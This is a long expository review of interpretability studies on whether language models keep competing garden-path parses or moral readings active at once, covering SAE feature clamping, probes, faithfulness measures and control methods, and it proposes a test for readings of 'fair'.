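The earliest of these language model studies looked only at the models' output. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) gave ambiguous fragments to GPT-2 and to an LSTM, an older type of neural network. They sampled 100 completions of each fragment and used a parsing program to classify each one by its parse. For example, "The scientist proved the theory" can continue with "through two experiments", which makes "the theory" the object of "proved" (the garden-path parse), or with "was correct", which makes it the subject of a new clause.

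GPT-2 used the alternative parse in 27% of its completions of "knew" fragments, and the LSTM used it in 19%. For "signed" fragments, the shares were only 3% and 4%. Adding the word "that" or a comma, which rules out the garden-path parse, raised the share to nearly 100%. Aina and Linzen conclude that models can track several analyses at once.

Their results show that the models give probability to continuations of both kinds. But as with the 60–40 split in answers about fairness, this doesn't show that the models represent both parses. They might only have learned which words tend to follow "proved the theory".

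Some of GPT-2's mistakes suggest more strongly that two parses can be active at once. When the fragment included the word that settles the parse, GPT-2 produced sentences such as "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned." Here "the tango" is the subject of "began", as the alternative parse requires, but GPT-2 then adds a comma and another main clause, as though the opening clause had only just ended. Aina and Linzen estimate that this error occurred in 25% of GPT-2's completions of such fragments and 8% of the LSTM's. They interpret it as a lingering effect of the garden-path parse. If so, both parses influenced the same output, but GPT-2 could also make this error if it tracks clause boundaries poorly.

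### Hanna and Mueller's experiment

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, ran the first direct test of co-active parses using SAE features. They adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 of each type, and studied Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They also made two unambiguous versions of each fragment by changing the verb. In "After the politician signed the bill", replacing "signed" with "rejected" forces the garden-path parse because "rejected" needs an object, while "arrived" forces the alternative. Each fragment and its two unambiguous versions form a triple much like those for "fair", with the same number of tokens in each version.

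To see which parse a model favoured, Hanna and Mueller compared the probabilities of two next tokens. A comma after "signed the bill", or a full stop after "knew the song", fits the garden-path parse, and "was" fits the alternative. The prompts meant to force one parse moved these probabilities in the expected direction. With "arrived", however, Pythia's lean towards the garden-path parse fell only to about zero, so the prompt didn't fully force the alternative parse, at least in that model. Hanna and Mueller suggest that such sentences are unnatural without a comma after the verb.

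They dropped the "brought" sentences from the main analysis because neither test token was likely. When the prompt forced the alternative parse, Pythia's top prediction was "to", which fits either parse.

For ambiguous "knew" fragments, both models favoured the alternative parse, whereas most of GPT-2's completions in Aina and Linzen's study used the garden-path parse. The models and sentences differ, but the measure may matter too. Counting only a full stop or "was" as the next word misses sentences like "The audience knew the band very well", which has the garden-path parse but continues with "very". Similarly, scoring only "yes" and "no" after a question about fairness could miss reasons or hedges.

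### Finding the features and changing them

Hanna and Mueller looked for features that affected the difference between the two probabilities. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimated each one's effect:

effect of switching a feature off ≈ its activation × average slope

The slope is how quickly the difference in probability changes as the feature's activation changes. Hanna and Mueller averaged it over ten steps between zero and the actual activation. They kept the features with large effects, which for Pythia meant 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences. They labelled all of these by hand because they had found language models poor at labelling grammatical features.

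Most of the features just detected a particular word. One responded only to "the", which doesn't favour either parse, but still affected the prediction. In the later layers, more features tracked grammar:

- One responded to subjects of embedded clauses, such as "the song" in "knew the song was too long". It supports the alternative parse.
- Another responded to object nouns and to nouns after prepositions. It supports the garden-path parse.
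- A third responded to places where an opening clause could end. At "bill" it supports the garden-path parse, but at "signed" it supports the alternative.

The clause-ending feature shows why a detector needs a fixed token position, because the same activity can support opposite parses at different words.

To test whether the features affected the model's predictions, Hanna and Mueller set their activations by hand during the forward pass (*clamping*). For the "signed" sentences in Pythia, they set subject features to 2.0 and object features to 0 at the final noun. They also set clause-ending features to 2.0 at the verb and 0 at the noun. This reversed the model's preference, making "was" more likely than a comma. For the "knew" sentences, they turned object features on and subject features off, together with features for verbs that introduce a clause, and again reversed the preference. Clamping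 the same number of random features had no effect. The result also held for Pythia on a larger set of about 15,900 sentences that included the original ones.

In Gemma, the intervention on "knew" sentences was less successful than "reversed" suggests. It raised the probability of the garden-path token from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered the probability of "was" to about one in a billion. Over 99% of the probability must have gone to other tokens, so it isn't clear that the model had adopted the garden-path parse.

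Clamping shows that the features can change which parse the model favours. It doesn't show that features for both parses were active beforehand, because the researchers themselves turned one group on. They also switched off the other group in the same run, so the results don't show how much each group contributed by itself.

### How much of the mechanism they found

Hanna and Mueller checked how well their selected features reproduced the full model's behaviour, a measure called *faithfulness*:

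faithfulness = average of [(*m* with selected features − *m* with none) ÷ (*m* with full model − *m* with none)]

Here *m* is the difference between the two test tokens' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. A faithfulness of 1 means that the selected features reproduce the full model's difference. The results were far from 1:

| Model | "Knew" sentences | "Signed" sentences |
|---|---|---|
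| Pythia-70M | 0.20 | 3.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.07 | 0.23 |

In Pythia, the selected features produced only a fifth of the difference for the "knew" sentences but 3.48 times the difference for the "signed" ones. Hanna and Mueller think the second figure is so high because they missed many features that support the garden-path parse. Getting a ratio near 1 required many hundreds of features for Pythia and more than a thousand for Gemma, too many to label by hand.

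The finding that particular features affect the output holds despite low faithfulness. But low faithfulness means we can't infer from the selected features how strongly the whole model supports each parse, especially for the "signed" sentences, where the missing features probably favour one side.

### Were both parses active on the same sentence?

To test whether both readings are active at once, Hanna and Mueller recorded the activations of the labelled features in Pythia's layers 3 to 5 while the model processed the ambiguous fragments. The features supporting the garden-path parse and those supporting the alternative each had an average activation between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half the features in each group were active. They conclude that the model explicitly represents both parses.

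The experiment uses separate detectors, as required, since subject and object features can both be active at the same noun. But neither the main text nor the appendices report how often features for both parses were active on the same sentence. Averages of 0.27 to 0.41 could come from a model that activates one group of features on some sentences and the other group on the rest.

The "more than half" figure is more helpful. If it is an average over the 24 sentences of a given type, then at least 13 sentences must have activated some feature for the garden-path parse, and at least 13 some feature for the alternative, because no sentence can activate more than 100% of a group. At least two sentences must therefore have activated features for both, since 13 + 13 − 24 = 2. The true number could easily be 24, but the published averages establish only two, and they don't show whether the features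 were active at the same word.

Hanna and Mueller also lack a baseline from similar sentences that allow only one parse. They argue that any activity is meaningful because SAE features are inactive on almost all inputs. That is true of text in general, but an object feature might be moderately active at any noun that follows a verb, even in "After the politician arrived the bill". They had already written unambiguous versions of their sentences, so comparing the features' activity on those would have been a natural control.

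The result is also less surprising because Hanna and Mueller selected features on the ambiguous sentences and then measured activity on the same sentences. A feature's estimated effect is its activation times a slope, so a feature that is never active has an effect of zero and can't be selected. As long as they found features of both kinds, the average activation of both groups had to be above zero. The selection doesn't guarantee that more than half would be active, but it makes high figures more likely. Choosing the features on one half of the sentences and counting joint activity on the other half would avoid this problem.

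Two parses being active at once is still a plausible explanation of the results, and probably the simplest. But the experiment gives stronger evidence that a model has features for both parses than that both are active on a typical ambiguous sentence.

### What the probes add

Hanna and Mueller also used probes, adapted from earlier work, that predict grammatical relations. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, had trained such probes to recover the structure of unfinished sentences. The probes could predict which continuation a model would prefer after an ambiguous opening, and using them to change the model's activations changed its behaviour.

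In Hanna and Mueller's version, each probe takes the residual-stream vectors of two words, such as "signed" and "bill", and estimates the probabilities that the noun depends on the verb, that the verb depends on the noun, and that the two are unrelated. In "signed the bill", the noun depends on the verb under the garden-path parse, while the two are unrelated under the alternative. The probes favoured the garden-path parse for the "signed" sentences and the alternative for the "knew" sentences, but gave moderate probability to both parses at every layer except the last, where they worked poorly.

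The three probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't show that both parses are strongly represented or that both are absent. The implausible third option has a probability near zero, so more probability for one parse means less for the other. A 50–50 result may mean that the activation contains both parses, or that it contains too little information about either. These probes therefore have the same limitation as an A-minus-B score.

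The appendix reports a baseline for the probes on unambiguous sentences. The probes usually favoured the correct parse, but in most cases they also gave some probability to the impossible one. They did worst on "signed" sentences that forced the alternative parse. A probability above zero is therefore not enough to show that a parse is present. The useful measure would be how much more probability the second parse gets on ambiguous sentences than on sentences that rule it out.

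The probes do provide some independent support for Hanna and Mueller's choice of features, because the two methods found some of the same grammatical information. In layers 3 and 4, 35% to 45% of the features Hanna and Mueller had selected were also among those that most affected the probes, whereas random selection would give almost no overlap.

### A different detector can favour a different parse

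A standard SAE analyses each token's activation separately, which may be a disadvantage when a reading depends on the relation between distant words. *Priors in Time* (2025) tests an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation in two:

activation = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

The predictable part and the new part use the same dictionary of features, but only the new part has to be sparse. The researchers trained this method and several standard SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, then grouped the words of garden-path sentences by how similar their feature activations were. For "The old man the boat", the groups from standard SAEs suggested the misleading parse, while those from the predictable part reflected the correct one, in which "man" is a verb.

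The researchers also compared 50 ambiguous sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". Only the predictable part showed consistent similarities between subject, verb and object across the two sets. This doesn't show that both parses were active together, and the predictable part may have an advantage because it is built from a weighted average of earlier tokens. But the model's activations were the same whichever method the researchers used. A researcher who used only the standard SAE might have concluded that Gemma had adopted the wrong parse.

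For "fair", it makes sense to use at least two kinds of detector. If an SAE finds only the identical-treatment reading on the open prompt, a method that takes account of earlier tokens might still find the other reading, particularly when the relevant facts are spread over a whole sentence.

### What happens after the ambiguity ends

Hanna and Mueller also asked whether a model goes back to its earlier, garden-path parse when it answers a question about the completed sentence. In people, that parse still affects answers after the sentence has ruled it out. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they often say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy.

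Hanna and Mueller distinguish two ways a model could handle the correction. In *repair*, it would reuse features it had already computed for the competing parses and adjust their influence. In *reanalysis*, it would start again from more basic information, such as the words and their parts of speech, and perhaps compute new grammatical features.

They tested this with two yes-or-no questions for each sentence, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Pythia scored 50%, which a model gets by always giving the same answer. Gemma scored 83.3% on the "knew" sentences and 70.9% on the "signed" ones, so they looked for the features behind Gemma's answers and compared them with the earlier ones:

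overlap = features in both sets ÷ features in either set

The overlap was 0% for the "knew" sentences and 0.2% for the "signed" ones. Changing the earlier grammatical features had little effect on Gemma's accuracy. The features that mattered most for the answers promoted "Yes" or "No" regardless of grammar, and some of them responded to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller found no sign of repair and no new grammatical features, so the process didn't look much like human reanalysis.

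Some of the low overlap may come from the method. The original set contains features that affect the choice between punctuation and "was", while the new set contains features that affect the choice between "Yes" and "No". Even if Gemma used the same grammatical information in both tasks, many of the strongest features would differ. The original sets were also very incomplete, with faithfulness values of 0.07 and 0.23. Ablation is better evidence, but there were only 48 questions for each type of sentence, so a single answer changes the result by about two percentage points.

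Tests of value terms should check again whether both readings are active when the model answers. Two readings that are active at the question mark may have no effect on the verdict, which could depend mainly on features that promote agreement. The companion case with equal visits helps detect this.

### Representing an ambiguity and recognising it

Hanna and Mueller distinguish *representing* an ambiguity from *recognising* it. A model represents an ambiguity if features for both parses are active. To recognise it, the model would also need a mechanism that detects that the parses exclude each other or chooses between them. People use this kind of recognition to understand puns. Hanna and Mueller found evidence of representation and left recognition to future research.

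In terms of the four claims about holding two readings, a model represents the readings if both are active at once (co-activity), and it recognizes the ambiguity if it registers that the input is ambiguous. Either can happen without the other, so finding "ambiguity neurons", which signal that a question is ambiguous, would not show that the model represents the readings.

A model's behaviour gives only hints about whether it recognises two readings. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on pairs such as the garden-path sentence "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion" and its reordered version, "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed". The model reasoned for longer on average about the garden-path sentences, though the difference was subtle. It may have noticed two parses, or it may have just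 found the sentences hard. Counting how often the reasoning spells out both parses would be more informative than measuring its length.

Comprehension errors are similarly hard to interpret. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and many language models questions about garden-path sentences. People and models both struggled with particular grammatical difficulties, and asking models to paraphrase the sentences or turn them into images gave similar results. A wrong answer suggests that the garden-path parse influenced the result, but doesn't show whether the correct parse was also active.

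### Do models keep more parses than people?

Garden-path sentences slow people down more than language models' surprisal predicts, as we would expect if the models are better than people at keeping several parses active. *Surprisal* is −log₂ of a word's probability, so less likely words have higher surprisal. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset", readers take more than 300 milliseconds longer over the words from "was" onwards than when the sentence begins "The girl who was fed". For GPT-2, the difference in surprisal is about 4 bits. In ordinary text, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so this difference predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

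Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether the number of parses explains this gap. Nobody can directly set how many parses GPT-2 keeps, so they used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict words and explicit parses together. These models calculate the probability of the next word by averaging over the parses they have kept:

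P(next word) = sum over parses of P(next word | parse) × P(parse)

An invented example shows why dropping a parse should increase surprisal. Suppose the garden-path parse has a probability of 95% and gives "was" a probability of 0.001, while the alternative has a probability of 5% and gives "was" 0.2. Keeping both parses gives "was" a total probability of about 0.011, or 6.5 bits of surprisal. Keeping only the garden-path parse gives 0.001, or 10 bits. The extra 3.5 bits or so predict only 7 milliseconds of additional reading time.

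Timkey and colleagues trained 20 of these models, let them keep between 1 and 1,000 parses, and compared the results with reading times from 2,000 people. Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted delay, except that models restricted to one parse chose so poorly that they gave low probabilities to words even in the unambiguous sentences. The largest effects usually came from keeping about 2 to 10 parses. But all the predicted delays were far too small. They remained too small when the researchers forced the models into the garden-path reading by removing every parse consistent with the correct interpretation.

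Timkey and colleagues conclude that the number of parses can't explain the gap, and suggest that people do something extra when a parse fails, such as reanalysing the sentence. Their experiment also shows that a model's low surprisal at the end of a garden-path sentence is not good evidence that it had the correct parse active all along, because even a model with only the wrong parse predicts a small delay. Similarly, a model that readily accepts a new definition of "fair" late in a conversation may not have represented that reading from the start. The experiment doesn't measure how many parses an ordinary language model keeps, because GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma have no explicit list of parses to count.

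### Running the test on "fair"

The triples for "fair" already provide most of the prompts, but they lack a baseline in which the facts stay the same and neither reading of "fair" is relevant. One option is to change the opening sentence to "By 'cheap' I mean that firms facing limited budgets get proper value", keep the case about school visits, and end with "Is that cheap?" If the detectors respond as strongly to this prompt as to the open one, they are probably tracking unequal visits or rural pupils instead of readings of "fair".

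The researcher can use some of the baseline prompts to set each detector's threshold, for instance so that the detector's score exceeds it on only 5% of them. If the detectors' errors were independent, both scores would exceed their thresholds on only 0.25% of baseline prompts. The errors may well be correlated, so the researcher should measure how often both scores exceed their thresholds on the remaining baseline prompts.

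The forced prompts provide a stricter comparison. Suppose both detectors are active on 70% of open prompts, but also on 65% of prompts that force the identical-treatment reading. The small difference would suggest that the detectors mostly respond to something the readings share, such as the general concept of fairness. This would not be conclusive, because mentioning one definition of fairness could also activate the model's representation of the other. That is hardly a problem with "After the politician rejected the bill", where grammar rules out the alternative parse.

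The sample must consist of many different cases, because repeated runs of one prompt share the same activations until the answer begins. The researcher should report the joint rate separately at "fair", at the question mark and just before the first word of the answer, because both readings may be active at some of these tokens but not others.

Finally, the researcher should ablate each reading's features separately on open prompts where both sets are active. Removing the identical-treatment features should make answers based on identical treatment less likely, and removing the tailored-treatment features should do the same for answers based on relevant differences. If only one ablation changes the answers, the model may represent both readings but use only one.

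## Probing for competing moral standards

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen and labelled in advance, unlike a sparse autoencoder. In 2026 several groups trained probes for moral standards such as duty, consequences and justice, which are closer to the readings of "fair" than word senses or parses are.

### Training a probe

To train a probe for "fair", a researcher would run the forced prompts for a few hundred cases through the model, record the activation **h** at one layer and one token (the question mark, say), and label each activation A or B. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which learns a list of weights **w** and a single number *b*:

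P(reading B) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. Training minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. The trained weights define a direction in activation space.

A probe's accuracy is informative only on new prompts. An activation may contain 4,096 numbers, and with only 400 training prompts, a linear probe can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random.

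Testing whether readings are active at the same time requires a separate probe for each one. The researcher can train each probe to distinguish prompts that force its reading from neutral prompts, such as the "cheap" version of the school-visits case, and then check that the probe for reading A scores higher on prompts that force A than on prompts that force B. A probe that fails this check may only detect fairness in general.

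### What accuracy leaves open

A probe can find information that has no effect on the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials in which a model had picked the wrong value from a set of candidates. A probe on the last layer still recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, where chance was about 2%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B. A word's broader category was often decodable, but the directions used to decode it only weakly influenced the model's predictions. A second reading of "fair" could likewise be decodable at the question mark but have no effect on the verdict.

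A probe can also learn the format of the prompts instead of the concept. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model is taking a test or helping a user. The standard training data contrasts benchmark questions with ordinary chat, so format and purpose always go together. A probe trained on this contrast in Llama-3.1-8B recognised 98.8% of the benchmark questions, but it also classified 94.5% of users' requests as tests when Devbunova rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

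Devbunova then trained a second probe on data that included both formats for both purposes, and the error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This is encouraging, but the probe may have learned to recognize each source, since its training data included examples from all four.

### Four controls

The first control is to test the probe on phrasings absent from its training data. Randomly holding out a fifth of the prompts isn't enough, because the held-out prompts use the same templates as the rest. For "fair", a probe trained on the definitions can be tested on the precedents about the dyslexic pupil.

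The second control is a classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the common version, called TF-IDF. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in the prompt, weighted up if few prompts contain the word and down if most do. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these lists. The best text-only classifier in that study used sequences of three to five characters instead of whole words, so it is worth trying several text-only classifiers.

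In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), word counts separated two classes of prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class ranks above a randomly chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A near-perfect probe on those prompts would therefore be weak evidence of anything beyond wording.

Intermediate results are harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of difficulty, from simple recall upwards. Word counts predicted the right level 73% of the time and a probe did so 90% of the time, with chance at about 17%. The probe clearly used information beyond word counts, but the extra 17 points need not reflect the concept of difficulty, because activations also contain information about word order and synonyms.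 *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a stronger result. A probe trained to recognise true statements about some mathematical structures was tested on statements about a structure that was not in its training data. It scored 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter model, while word counts scored 0.20.

A classifier that uses only word counts will label the definitions of "fair" with 100% accuracy, because every definition contains "identical" or "tailored", which reveals its label. No probe can do better, so only a probe's accuracy on the precedents is informative.

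The third control uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word.

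selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but in the random task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

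Assigning random tags to words doesn't work as a control when every prompt contains "fair", but shuffling the labels can. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used shuffling to test whether its probes detected only how far a model had got in its reasoning. It shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and the real probes still beat the shuffled ones by more than 0.26 on average. For "fair", the researcher can randomly swap the A and B labels within each pair of forced prompts, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times. The probe trained on the real labels should be more accurate than nearly all of those trained on shuffled labels.

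Finally, the researcher has to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses what the probe detects. A common method removes the probe's direction during the forward pass. If **w** has length 1:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **w**)**w**

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that removing the feature a probe uses doesn't show whether the model needs the information, because the information usually survives elsewhere in the activation. Researchers often conclude that the model needs the information if its accuracy drops after the removal, and that it doesn't if accuracy stays the same. Suppose an activation has two entries that both equal some property *y*, and the probe uses the first. Setting that entry to zero leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can recover *y* from the second entry. The model's answers will change if it was using the first entry and stay the same if it was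 using the second, but *y* is still available in both cases.

Jiang found this pattern in models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After the removal, a new probe was almost exactly as accurate as the old one in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

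The opposite mistake is to assume that a direction matters to the model as it does to the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truthfulness probe for Gemma 2 9B. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features from both lists changed 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 important only to the probe changed 6%, and ablating 16 random features changed 1%.

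### Five ethical frameworks in six models

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used questions from ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sections for deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. Each probe learned to predict the benchmark's answers in one section. The justice probe predicted whether a scenario was just, but it did not learn to tell justice from the other frameworks.

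In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utilitarian probe 84%. Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four sections. They reasoned that a probe trained on one framework should work about equally well on all the others if models had only a single scale from good to bad. Instead, accuracy varied widely. The deontology probe was right on 67% of virtue questions, while the commonsense probe was right on 51% of justice questions, which is about chance. The probes' confidence also stayed high when they were wrong.

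Xu and colleagues conclude that models have partly separate representations for the frameworks, but even a model with only one scale from good to bad would produce uneven transfer between the sections, because their tasks differ. The virtue task is to judge whether a behaviour reflects a trait, which depends on the meaning of words like "honest" as much as on right and wrong. In the utilitarian section, two scenarios appear in random order and the task is to pick the preferable one, so the label is whether the better scenario comes first.

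Xu and colleagues ran further checks after submitting the paper, and the results count against the stronger interpretation. The probes' predictions for the original scenarios correlated only weakly with their predictions for paraphrased versions. Steering models along the probes' directions changed their preference for option A or option B but did not improve their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the probes partly follow surface features of the benchmark. They still consider the uneven transfer a sound descriptive finding, and it is, though it describes the benchmark's templates as well as the models.

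### Conflicting standards or hard cases?

The same study contains the result that comes closest to a test for competing readings. Xu and colleagues asked whether a model's answers vary more when its deontology and utilitarian probes disagree. If *p*_d and *p*_u are the two probes' probabilities, the conflict score is:

conflict = |*p*_d − *p*_u| × the smaller of the two confidences, where confidence = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

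Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0, because the second probe's output is maximally uncertain. The researchers took scenarios with high and low scores, generated ten answers to each, and measured the entropy of the choices, which is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if they split evenly. The correlation between conflict score and entropy was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

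These correlations probably overstate the relationship across all scenarios, because the sample left out the middle half of the conflict scores. The Mistral and Llama figures also rest on only 62 scenarios each. A more basic problem is that each prompt follows one section's template, so at least one of the two probes is always applied to a kind of question it was not trained on. Since the probes give high-confidence outputs even when they fail to transfer, some of the "conflict" may be one probe's error.

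Difficulty is another explanation, as Xu and colleagues point out. A long or confusing scenario could make the probes disagree and also make the answers vary, without the model representing two standards. The usual correction is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely *x* and *y* are related after accounting for *z*:

partial correlation = (*r*_xy − *r*_xz × *r*_yz) ÷ √[(1 − *r*_xz²)(1 − *r*_yz²)]

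If difficulty had a correlation of 0.6 with both conflict and entropy, the numerator for Mistral would be 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so difficulty would explain the whole result. The real values are unknown because the researchers did not run this analysis.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found directions for dilemmas between two moral values. The directions for the individual values only partly explained these dilemma directions. However, the probes contrasted dilemmas with neutral sentences, not with equally hard moral questions that involve no conflict.

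An experiment on "fair" can test whether probe disagreement comes from competing readings or from difficulty by varying the two independently. The two readings give different verdicts on the extra school visits and the same verdict on a firm that visits only its directors' old schools. Each case can come with clear facts or with confusing ones, such as contradictory visit records. If probe disagreement rises whenever the facts are confusing, even where the verdicts match, it is tracking difficulty. If it rises when the verdicts differ and the facts are clear, competing readings become a much better explanation.

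### Rule versus consequence

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, built a dataset with this kind of crossed design. Half the questions frame a judgment in terms of a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and half in terms of outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved..."). In each group, the correct answer is "acceptable" for half the questions and "unacceptable" for the rest. If the answer to most rule questions were "unacceptable", a probe for framing could succeed by detecting disapproval.

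The dataset has 1,452 examples. Of these, 1,200 are moral questions from ETHICS and two other benchmarks, which are split into 720 for training, 240 for validation and 240 for testing. Shi wrote another 32 with new phrasings. The remaining 220 are legal questions that are not used for the published results. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the activations came from the last token of the prompt.

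Shi trained one probe for the framing and another for the correct answer, and used each probe's weights as a direction. At layer 10 of Qwen, scores along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the answer. Scores along the answer direction correlated at 0.86 with the answer and 0.02 with the framing. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.03, and the other models gave similar results. Shi concludes that the models do not represent framing and judgment on a single scale of strictness.

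That conclusion is reasonable, although part of the independence comes from the design. The design made the framing and answer labels uncorrelated, so two scores that each follow their own label closely can't be strongly correlated with each other. The answer probe was also right on all 240 test questions, while Qwen answered only 61% of them correctly. Either Qwen didn't use information that was available by layer 10, or the probe relied on a clue in the benchmarks' wording.

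The framing probe was also right on every test question, but so were classifiers that used only word counts. Shi therefore trained the probe on three of the four sources of questions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each source. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% on three sources, but 52% on the deontology questions from ETHICS. Both framings of those questions open with "Given that" and an excuse, so the probe failed only on the source whose framings have similar openings. Shi's average of 96.7% excludes this source, and including it lowers the average to 85.4%.

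### The test on new phrasings

The 32 handwritten questions use phrasings that don't appear in the training data:

| Classifier | 240 test questions | 32 new phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector | 87.9% | 75.0% (24 right) |
| Probe at layer 10 | 100% | 59.4% (19 right) |
| Counts of single words | 100% | 50.0% (16 right) |
| Counts of word pairs | 100% | 43.8% (14 right) |

The probe scored 0.594, or 19 out of 32. Random guessing would get 16 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(32 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.8. The probe is only about one standard deviation above chance, and random guessing would do at least as well about 19% of the time. The keyword detector, a list of framing words that Shi chose by hand, is 2.8 standard deviations above chance.

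The probe beats the better word-count classifier, which uses single words, by 0.094, or three questions. Shi gives this advantage as 0.156, but that is the probe's advantage over the word-pair classifier, which did worse. Shi acknowledges that the probe is not the best available detector of framing and that surface wording may explain the results. Still, three extra correct answers are too few to support the claim that the probe generalises beyond the wording of its training templates.

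Some of the keyword detector's success was unavoidable, because a question's wording has to show whether it is about a rule or an outcome. Qwen could still have a general representation of the difference despite the probe's low score. Training on a few templates doesn't keep a probe from relying on their wording, and a probe trained on hundreds of varied phrasings might do better.

### Steering and the conflict pairs

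Shi then added the framing direction to the activation at the last token:

**h** → **h** + α**v**

Here **v** is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. At α = 60, the added vector was about 14% as long as a typical activation at that layer of Qwen. Shi measured the change in the log odds of answers such as "acceptable" or "yes" over answers such as "unacceptable" or "no". On rule-framed questions, steering raised this measure by 2.0 when the correct answer was "acceptable" and by 2.9 when it was "unacceptable", which multiplies the odds of approval by about 8 and 18. Steering the other way on outcome-framed questions lowered it by 0.6 and 1.4. At α = 40, the framing direction changed the measure by 1.7 on average, while two random directions changed it by 0.8 and 0.6, so random disturbance alone does not explain the framing direction's effect.

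It is less clear whether steering changes how the model weighs rules against outcomes. Shi reports that steering with α = 60 makes approval more likely for both framings, as a general push towards "acceptable" would. But in a comparison of ten layers, steering at the same layer and strength lowered the measure for rule-framed questions by 1.1 and 0.1 and raised it for outcome-framed ones by 0.9 and 1.2. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and the interpretation depends on which set of results is right.

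Ten conflict pairs, made from twenty of the handwritten questions, were meant to settle this. Each pair uses one scenario with opposite correct answers under the two framings. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and two patients, a ten-year-old and a seventy-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving the drug to the older patient is acceptable if the first-come rule must be followed, but not if what matters is that the child would gain about 60 more years of life.

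Steering raised Qwen's accuracy on the ten rule-framed questions from four to seven. On the outcome-framed questions, accuracy stayed at eight and no answer changed, although the log odds moved by 2.6. Shi argues that a general push towards approval would have changed answers under both framings. But Shi also suggests that the outcome-framed answers didn't change because Qwen was already very confident in them. If so, a general push would have left them unchanged too. The sample is also tiny. If each of the three changed answers had been equally likely to become right or wrong, all three would have become right one time in eight.

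Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Shi concludes from this that the directions are not uniquely necessary. That conclusion is suitably cautious, because Jiang found that the same information often remains elsewhere in the activation.

### From one reasoning step to the next

All these experiments take one activation per prompt, but a model that reasons in writing could switch standards partway through. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) therefore tracks the standards from step to step. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each answered 1,200 moral questions in four written steps. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

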